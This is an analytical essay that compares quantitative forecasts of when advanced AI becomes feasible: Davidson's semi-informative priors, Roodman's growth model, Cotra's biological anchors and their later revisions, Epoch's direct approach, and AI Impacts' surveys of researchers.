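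The starting date matters less. At f = 1/300, moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Around 2000, a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have. Starting in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the chance to 0.2% if every year counts equally. But a year in the Bronze Age produced far less technology than a year today. If each year counts in proportion to its technological progress, all the time before 1956 adds only about 139 trials, and the chance is 3.1%.

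With yearly trials from 1956, no value of f gives a probability close to Carlsmith's 65%. Even Laplace's value of 50%, which Davidson rejects as absurdly high, gives only a 43% chance by 2070 as of the start of 2021.

### Counting research and computation instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. As an alternative, Davidson counts a trial each time the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 1%. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort AGI will take, and because research in most fields seems to get harder as it goes on.

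Davidson assumes that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and that AI research grows by 11%. AI research therefore counts as about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4% to 8%, because it also adds more failed trials before 2020. Davidson assumes that growth slows to 4% after 2036. If it stayed at 11% until 2070, the same calculation would give a chance of about 21% by then.

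He also tries counting a trial for each 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far, which has grown faster still. To compare the two measures, he uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. That is between five and six halvings, and the total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. This gives a 7% chance by 2036 if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

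His central figure for computation is higher, at 15%, because he averages in some estimates that rely on biology. One of them assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which a draft by his colleague Ajeya Cotra put at 10^41 FLOP. In this estimate, he counts failures only from the point when a training run reaches the computation a brain might use in two weeks, about 10^21 FLOP. AI passed that point recently, so there are few failures to count and the estimated chance of success stays high.

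Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036 are:

| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He combines them by giving each way of counting a weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then shifts weight away from the versions that made AGI likely before 2020, since it didn't happen. This gives a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so his central estimate for 2070 must be between the two. His most aggressive assumptions give 35% by 2100. Carlsmith's estimate for 2070, thirty years earlier, is nearly twice as high, so unless he thought APS systems were far easier to build than AGI, most of his confidence must have come from other evidence.

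### Is it right to ignore partial success?

Davidson's method treats every year that ends without AGI as the same kind of failure. The yearly version of the estimate therefore fell from 12% to 11% between the start of 2021 and the end of 2026, even though AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The estimate would have fallen by the same amount if the field had made no progress in those six years.

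Davidson offers the figure as a starting point and says people should rely on it less the more they trust evidence about the technology itself. In 2021 he thought such evidence pointed towards a later date, at least in the near term, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. He showed that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. He also says the method is less useful when we can measure how far a technology has come and how fast it is improving, as with the number of transistors on a chip. People disagree about whether AI progress can be measured this way in 2026, but the argument for ignoring that progress has become much weaker.

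One of Davidson's variations shows how much this evidence could matter. Suppose AGI requires several separate achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 50%, and 64 years of work have failed to produce the ones that remain. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement remains and 0.8% if three remain. The number already completed makes no difference, because the calculation assumes that success at one achievement is independent of success at the others. Davidson calls this assumption "fairly unrealistic". A forecaster who had watched researchers solve 997 problems out of a thousand would give them a better chance of solving the last three.

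Critics have also objected to the idea of trials. A comment under *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the method from the research organisation Epoch AI, denies that there is any clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all the later ones. The method does imply that AGI was more likely in 1956 than in any year since, which is odd. Davidson, who also discusses the problem in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, answers that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability curve. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps, the chance was very low in the early years, but after about 50 years it was within a factor of two of the chance in the simple version. This holds only if both versions give the same chance of success in the first century and neither includes information about how many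 steps are left. He admits that his defence is inconclusive.

One academic reviewer disliked reducing the uncertainty to a single probability and would have kept several distributions, each with a weight. Davidson replied that merging them is fine for someone who wants the best result on average, but not for someone who wants to avoid the worst regrets. The economist Robin Hanson complained in his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) that readers of non-ideal mathematical papers have to dig for key assumptions. Davidson's most important assumption, f, is at least easy to find, and he says openly that the evidence for it is weak.

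### Roodman's model of economic growth

Another approach uses the history of the whole economy. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which Carlsmith also drew on, David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) going back to 10,000 BCE.

Over most of economic history, the world economy took less and less time to double in size, whereas under exponential growth the doubling time would have stayed constant. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people.

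In a simple model of this loop, the growth rate is proportional to some positive power of the economy's size. If that power is one, each doubling of the economy also doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125 years, and the whole infinite series fits into 2,000 years. No real economy can become infinite, so the model must eventually fail, but the curve becomes extremely steep before then. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that Roodman's version gives a 50% probability that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. At that rate the economy doubles in less than three years, compared with more than twenty at 3% a year.

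The last 150 years don't fit this pattern well. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate over that time. A critic of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* recalls the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that a similar model of population matched the data from a million years ago until about two centuries ago. The model then stopped working because, above a certain income, people no longer had more children as they grew richer. Without that link, there is no reason to expect growth to keep accelerating by itself.

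AI could restore the link between output and ideas if machines could do research, because more output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas. But this is a reason to expect faster growth once such machines exist, and Roodman's data contain no information about how hard they are to build. Deriving a date for AI from his curve requires assuming that growth will return to its ancient trend on schedule and that only AI could cause this. The past 150 years count against the first assumption. The early part of the curve also rests on rough guesses, since nobody measured world output in ancient times.

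Even if Roodman's model were right about growth, it would forecast an economic transformation, which might not come at the same time as APS systems. The model can help someone who already expects such systems think about how much difference they might make, but it gives very little reason to expect them by 2043 or by 2070.

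## Estimates from the computing power required

Ajeya Cotra's model, the main quantitative source behind Carlsmith's 65%, is an attempt to estimate how hard advanced AI is to build, which Roodman's growth curve leaves out. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when an AI project could first afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it.

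Her question is close to the feasibility premise, because both are about what someone could build and pay for. But APS systems are probably an easier milestone than hers, so her dates are more likely to be too late than too early for APS systems.

Cotra first estimates how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She then estimates how fast better algorithms will reduce that requirement and how fast the amount of computation a project can buy will grow. In her model, the probability of arrival by a given year is the probability that the biggest spender could buy the required computation by then.

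### From the brain to a training run

Cotra starts with the brain because it proves that general intelligence is possible. Her central estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. She draws on an earlier report by Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing about 0.1 to 2 times a second. She multiplies her estimate by ten because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less efficient than brains. This gives 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second.

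Cotra next estimates the size of the network in parameters, the numbers it learns during training. She assumes that a transformative model would have about the same ratio of parameters to computation as existing networks, and gets about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Bigger networks need more training data. Cotra used scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's performance depends on its size, data and computation, to estimate that the number of data points grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. According to a comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, her later post about the model, this comes to a median of 22 trillion data points. The computation is then:

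training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

The middle term, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word of a text, or a year for learning to run a research project. With a horizon of nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the formula gives 10^16 × 32,000 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's median for horizons around that length is 3 × 10^34, presumably because she combined whole probability distributions and not just their midpoints.

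She calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thinks anything from one second to several years is plausible. It might be long because a transformative model may have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution selected for over whole lifetimes. It might be short because trainers can reward steps that they know will pay off later, as adults praise children for doing homework. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had a horizon of only about two minutes but played games of about 20 minutes well, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

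The average horizon is very sensitive to assumptions about how training data is divided among skills. Suppose a fixed share of the data goes to skills on the shortest timescale, one second, the same share of the remainder goes to the next timescale, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

### The six anchors

Cotra covers the range of horizons with three "neural network" anchors and adds three others. She weights each anchor by her probability that it best describes how to train a transformative model with the least computation.

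| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network; 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million); 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
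| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network; 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network; 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a billion seconds at 10^15 FLOP per second, or 10^24 FLOP, which is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. She also reasons that if a training run companies could easily afford were enough, one of them would already have built a transformative model. She therefore rules out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23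 FLOP and gives less weight to anything below 10^27, which removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raises its median to 10^28.

She estimates that evolution used about 10^41 FLOP. This assumes 10^16 seconds since the first neurons and an average of 10^21 animals alive at a time, each using 10^4 FLOP per second, about the brainpower of a tiny worm. She thinks there is a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough, because AI has already done much better than evolution at some tasks. For example, AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than one second of evolution. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

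The weights are judgements, and Cotra says they depend on intuitions that differ between people. She gives the medium horizon the most weight because horizons of hours or days seem long enough to train a model for much more valuable work than horizons of seconds or minutes. If the distributions didn't overlap, the overall median would equal the medium-horizon median, so a typical requirement is about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

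### When someone could afford it

Three trends close the gap. Epoch AI gives Cotra's assumptions in its guide to the model:

- **Hardware:** the price of computation halves every 2.5 years or so, and levels off after falling by a factor of about a million.
- **Algorithms:** the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- **Spending:** after a fast rise until 2025, the most that anyone will spend on one training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Cotra based this limit on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

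The limit on spending also settles something that Carlsmith left open, which is whose budget counts.

The model gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Carlsmith cites it as giving more than 65% by 2070. Cotra assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century if it requires more computing power than the evolution anchor.

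A rough calculation shows where the 2070 figure comes from. AlphaStar's training used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about a million dollars, so a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, it falls by a factor of a million in fifty years, and a dollar buys 10^23 FLOP in 2070. If the largest economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its GDP will then be about a trillion dollars, which buys 10^35 FLOP. That is enough for the medians of the four anchors that require the least computation, whose weights add up to 65%. For the long-horizon anchor, better algorithms would also have to reduce the computation required by a factor of 1,000, and for the evolution anchor by a factor of a million. This is only an approximation because the distributions are wide, but it shows how directly the forecast for 2070 depends on the weights.

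Cotra's personal forecast originally put about 15% on transformative AI by 2036. Two years later, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. The main reason was that she now required less of a system for it to count as transformative. She thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the systems could then speed up the rest. She also thought training with short horizons was more likely to work, and progress had surprised her.

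The revision changes the forecast for the next two decades more than the forecast for 2070. Her probability of transformative AI rises by 15 percentage points in the four years to 2040 but by only ten in the following decade, which some readers found odd. One defence is that spending on AI can't keep growing as fast as it does in a boom, so if the boom ends without transformative AI, each later year adds less to the probability. Someone who reasons this way can move their median ten years earlier without becoming much more confident that transformative AI will arrive by 2070.

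### A simplified example

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that training a transformative model would take 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, that the largest training run of 2025 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020.

By 2025, five years of better algorithms have reduced the requirement by a factor of 3^5, or 243, to about 4 × 10^31 FLOP. The largest run is still about 82,000 times too small. If computation now grows fivefold each year and algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows 15-fold each year. The gap then closes in log(82,000)/log(15), or about 4.2 years, which is about 2029. If effective compute grows only threefold each year, the gap closes in a little over ten years, in about 2035.

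The same calculation works for other requirements:

| FLOP required with 2020 algorithms | Effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Effective compute grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 (short horizon) | 2027 | 2029 |
| 10^34 | 2029 | 2035 |
| 10^38 (long horizon) | 2033 | 2044 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 2035 | 2050 |

Every date in the table falls well before 2070. Within this framework, a forecaster who doubts the feasibility premise therefore has to believe that growth will slow greatly, or that no amount of computation in this range would be enough. Growth will surely slow at some point, because chips, power and money are limited, and ten years of fivefold annual growth would make a training run about ten million times larger than in 2025.

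### Objections to the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects to using biology at all to forecast AI. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed his essay on the subject in *Biological Anchors* (2022). In Alexander's paraphrase, people keep making biological estimates that never work, and two years before AGI arrives, someone will publish another one that puts it thirty years away. Open Philanthropy responds that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. That would show the method is stable, but its estimates could still all be wrong.

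Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, defended Cotra's model in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thinks most of the critique targets assumptions about how people will develop transformative AI that Cotra explicitly does not make. He gives his own reading in the title of another post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the brute-force method of training one enormous AI model would work, transformative AI is feasible by the time someone can afford to do it, and a cleverer method could only make it feasible sooner. Cotra's model is therefore more useful for judging feasibility by a deadline like 2070 than for picking a year. But it provides a bound only if the brute-force method would work, which the biological comparison can't establish.

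Using the brain's size also raises a more specific problem. In 2022 researchers found that training is most efficient when data increases in proportion to parameters, which takes more data than Cotra had assumed. If a transformative model must be about as big as a brain, this raises the computing power required, even though the training method is more efficient. Another comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* suggests dropping the assumption that the model must be that big. A brain can't double its data without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so it may be much bigger than it would need to be with more data. A smaller network could then reach human level if developers trained it for longer. Others replied that total computation matters more than how developers divide it between size and data.

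Another difficulty is that the anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted. Cotra gives an 80% chance that the computing power implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but can see how someone might say one third. That person would probably end up well below 65% for 2070, even if they agreed with Cotra about brains, prices and algorithms. Roodman reviewed the draft, and according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his main criticism was of its ecumenical approach.

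Cotra's weighted average treats the anchors as competing hypotheses, one of which is about right. This keeps the spread between them, which seems more honest than combining them as noisy measurements of the same quantity. The standard rule for combining two such measurements, described in a comment under Roodman's review, gives more weight to the more precise one and produces a narrower distribution than either alone. That narrowing is hard to defend here because the lifetime and evolution anchors rest on incompatible ideas about what training has to accomplish.

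Other critics doubt that computation will be enough without new ideas, just as a Victorian engineer could not have reached the Moon by building larger steamships. Alexander replies in his review that a new idea usually reduces the computation needed for something that was already possible in principle. With an absurd amount of computation, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible sequence of moves, and everything people have since learned about Go programs only reduces the amount required. On this view, the model already includes new ideas as algorithmic progress. This works if ideas arrive steadily, but if advanced AI depends on one missing idea, past rates of improvement give little indication of when someone will have it. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" is the model's only allowance for requirements beyond the anchors, and she thought 25% would also be defensible.

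Data could also run short. One comment gives Cotra's median as 22 trillion data points and cites an estimate of only about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text. Developers can also train on audio, video and tasks with human feedback, so the shortage of text is more a reason to expect higher costs than a hard limit.

### Deriving the requirement from scaling laws

Researchers at Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", which estimates the computing power required without relying on biology. Language models learn to predict the next token of text that people wrote. Their average error, or loss, falls fairly regularly as training computation grows. It approaches a floor because no model could predict exactly what a person will write next. The gap between the loss and this floor, called the excess loss, measures how much the model's text still differs from human text.

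Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to work out whether a person or the model wrote it. On average, each token of human text gives the judge an amount of evidence equal to the excess loss. The length of text the judge needs is therefore about:

(evidence required) / (excess loss per token)

If the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the evidence must add up to the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. With an excess loss of 0.01 per token, that takes about 460 tokens, roughly a page. If the excess loss halves, the judge needs two pages. If even this judge couldn't distinguish a model's writing from a scientist's over a whole research paper, the model could presumably do the intellectual work that goes into the paper. The forecaster chooses a length of text, calculates how small the excess loss must be, and uses a scaling law to estimate how much computation a model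 would need to reach it.

If, for illustration, every hundredfold increase in computation halved the excess, going from one page to 32 pages would take five halvings, or 10^10 times as much computation. So the choice of length matters about as much as the choice of horizon in Cotra's model, and both are judgements.

The direct approach is supposed to give an upper bound, because imitating experts perfectly is harder than doing their work, and real readers are easier to fool than the ideal judge. The bound is less secure for APS systems, because Carlsmith's definition requires outperforming the best scientists, and a perfect imitation would only equal them. A tireless imitation that runs at many times human speed might well qualify, though. The approach also relies on scaling laws for predicting text, which don't cover the trial-and-error training on tasks that developers now use as well.

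### What has happened to the inputs since

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) revisits the model using a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Crox compared Davidson's later version of the model, which includes AI's contribution to AI research, with data and projections from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Crox's figure was 3 times.

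Over five years, the slower rate gives an improvement of about four times, and the faster rate gives one of 243 times. Cotra acknowledged that she had researched this input less than any other. She relied mainly on the OpenAI image-recognition study that Davidson also used, then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a result that nobody has achieved. But even the study's unadjusted figure is only about 1.7 times a year. Alexander explains the gap by citing later research that found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

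Crox estimated that training computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. Multiplying this by the improvement in algorithms gives a growth factor of about 10.7 a year for effective compute. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6. At the higher rate, the lines in the simplified example cross just before 2030. Davidson's model also gave 2030 for AGI when Crox entered the new numbers.

Alexander concludes that one bad estimate ruined a forecast that was otherwise impressively good. He has a good case, but the evidence is thinner than it looks. He supports the corrected date by noting that it matches what people in the field now expect, but nobody can check it yet because AGI as the model defines it hasn't arrived. Cotra's change of mind in 2022 also had little to do with algorithmic efficiency. She changed the milestone and her view of the horizons, which suggests that more than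 one input was open to question.

The retrospective is less convincing on the anchors. Alexander thinks we can rule out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But Cotra's horizon describes the experience a model needs in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence that short horizons are enough. Alexander also argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. That is true of the median but not of the probability by 2070, which depends on how much weight is placed on computing requirements that will still be out of reach by then.

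Alexander also discusses an objection by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who argued that the model depends almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper and denser chips, will continue. Alexander replies that this is just one background assumption among many, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before the trend ends. But the objection has some force against Cotra's original 2070 figure. If the price of computation had stayed where it was when DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a trillion dollars would buy only 10^29 FLOP, which is less than the short-horizon anchor requires unless algorithms improve a hundredfold.

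Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty, because it used single values instead of distributions for the rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms. This criticism has held up best, and it also applies to the corrected model, because a forecaster who replaces 1.3 with 3 but still treats the number as certain will again be too sure of the date.

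It is now starting to be possible to test the anchors against events. In the simplified example, the largest training run of 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, already ten times the median of the lifetime anchor. Effective compute would reach the short-horizon median by about 2027. If those figures are roughly right and the early 2030s pass without a transformative model, forecasters should shift weight from the anchors that require less computation to those that require more, for which it matters much more how long the growth in computation can last.

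## Surveys of AI researchers

Another way to forecast advanced AI is to ask the people who build it. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Carlsmith took his expert figures from the first survey, which he dates to 2017, when its results came out.

### How AI Impacts runs the surveys

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI venues to take its surveys. Until 2022 these venues were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and since 2023 they have been five conferences and a journal. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. For the December 2024 survey it invited 19,874 and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580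 replies remained.

In the two questions about human-level performance, some researchers forecast HLMI, which covers every task, and others forecast full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and Carlsmith's premise is also about feasibility.

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways and randomly assigns each researcher to one. In the "fixed years" version, researchers give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the "fixed probabilities" version, they give the number of years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Either way, each researcher gives three points on a cumulative probability curve.

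In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues combined the answers from 2022 and 2023 by fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each researcher's three points, then averaging the curves year by year. If three researchers' curves stood at 10%, 60% and 95% in 2050, the average for that year would be 55%. The "median year" in the results is the year when this average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the middle researcher's own median year.

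### What the researchers expect

| Survey | Researchers | Median year, HLMI | Median year, full automation | HLMI by 2070 | Full automation by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | Just over 50% | Under 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | Just over 50% | Under 50% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | Roughly 65% | Roughly 30% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | Over 50% | Under 50% |

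The medians for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth come from Portfolio. AI Impacts first gave the 2022 median for HLMI as 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, when the latest answers were more than 18 months old.

The figures for 2070 are less exact. A median year shows only whether the probability by 2070 is above or below 50%. For the 2023 survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives more points on the average curve for HLMI, which reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A straight line between them gives 61% by 2070, and the curve's actual value is probably a little higher because curves like this flatten as they rise. The curve for full automation reaches 20% in 2051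 and 50% around 2110, which gives about 30% by 2070 by the same method.

The researchers' 2023 forecast for HLMI by 2070 happens to be about the same as Carlsmith's 65% for APS systems, and their forecast for full automation is about half that.

### How much the averaging matters

A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. Adamczewski found a case where a researcher gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly, the overall result barely changed.

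Choosing how to combine the curves is harder. If one researcher gives 10% and another gives 1%, their average is 5.5%. If the second researcher says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, although that researcher is ten times more doubtful. Multiplying the two researchers' odds and taking the square root gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski couldn't use this method because many researchers answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result zero. Averaging the years doesn't work well either, because a few people gave enormous numbers. In 2023 the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years.

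He uses the median of the researchers' probabilities for each year, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. He also pools the answers on HLMI and full automation, weighting them equally. The pooled curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103, so it gives slightly less than 50% by 2070. Most of the difference from the published HLMI forecast comes from pooling the two questions.

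### Similar questions, very different dates

Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of all occupations should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers all tasks. But in the 2016 survey, researchers expected full automation 75 years after HLMI. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", but this can't explain much of it. For that assumption to explain the whole drop from 65% to 30% by 2070, researchers would have to think it more likely than not that a disruption will keep machines from taking over every occupation by then.

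The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. This makes them think about hard cases, and the date for "all occupations" depends on the hardest one. Someone asked about "every task" without these earlier questions may picture a typical task and give too early a date. But thinking about surgeons might also remind respondents of licences and patients' preferences, which they are supposed to ignore.

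A third method gives a date closer to the HLMI forecast than to the one for full automation. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This is weaker evidence for the earlier date than it appears, because HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level. The estimate is more relevant to APS systems, which need to excel only in some areas.

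The inconsistency also affects what people learn about the surveys secondhand. Adamczewski found seven papers that cited the 2023 forecasts for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Someone who knew the survey only from those six would think that researchers expect human-level machines around the middle of this century, and wouldn't learn that a similar question produced a date in the next century.

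The two ways of asking about dates produce another large gap. In 2023, researchers who were given fixed probabilities and had to name years put HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years and had to name probabilities put it 34 years away. The unprocessed answers show how this affects a forecast for 2070. The median answer to the fixed-years question was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, or by 2063. The median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was a 90% chance within 50 years, or by 2073. It is hard to believe that the same group holds both views, since its probability would have to rise by 40 points in ten years. Perhaps people who have to name a year for 90% assume that HLMI will happen, whereas people who are given a list of years can write a low probability beside each.

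Anchoring, in which people's answers depend on the numbers or examples in front of them, is a real problem for this survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Grace says her team tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and that it keeps several framings because earlier surveys had shown how sensitive answers were to wording. Using several framings reveals the problem but doesn't solve it, because the published forecast for HLMI averages the answers from two framings, and there is no particular reason to think the truth lies halfway between them.

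Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost the same. Even the longer of the two HLMI forecasts in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The larger pool of researchers doesn't explain the drop, since people from the four added venues had similar opinions to the rest.

ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and the date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but it's unclear how much the researchers had learned about the technology in that time. For the 32 narrower tasks that AI Impacts asked about both times, the expected dates moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of the 32 moved further away. Dates that are already near can't move as far, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest may be a change in the general mood about AI, which could reverse as quickly.

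### Would the people who didn't answer have said something different?

Response rates were only 10% to 15%, so the missing researchers could change the result substantially. For example, if the 15% who answered put 65% on HLMI by 2070, and the other 85% would have put 45% on it, the average for everyone invited would be 48%. A comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raises this objection and suggests that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

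Grace replies in the FAQ that such response rates are normal for large surveys, and cites an analysis that implies a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Her team also tries to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents receive $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few people left after seeing what the later questions were about. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else.

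That last check is good evidence that worried respondents don't account for the survey's risk figures. It is weaker evidence about the forecast dates, because someone can be excited about AI and expect it soon without ever having thought about its dangers.

Two other findings suggest that the surveys put HLMI too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI sooner than those who took it in North America, but they were only 84% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, since these companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than those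 at the leading companies. The group was small and the question was different, but if company staff also expect HLMI sooner, including more of them would give an earlier date.

Researchers at AI companies see unreleased systems, which is real evidence, but they also chose to work at companies that bet on fast progress, so their view is not necessarily more accurate. The whole field is self-selected in this way to some extent. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. A higher response rate wouldn't correct this, because people who thought AI was a dead end mostly went to work on something else.

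### Does building AI make people good at forecasting it?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The respondents' forecasts differ so much that many must be far off. In Adamczewski's pooled results for 2023, a quarter of researchers gave less than a 1% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

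An average forecast can be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, as long as their errors point in different directions. But AI researchers read the same papers and use the same systems, so they can all be surprised at once. In December 2024, as Todd notes, their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI appears to have done so in 2026.

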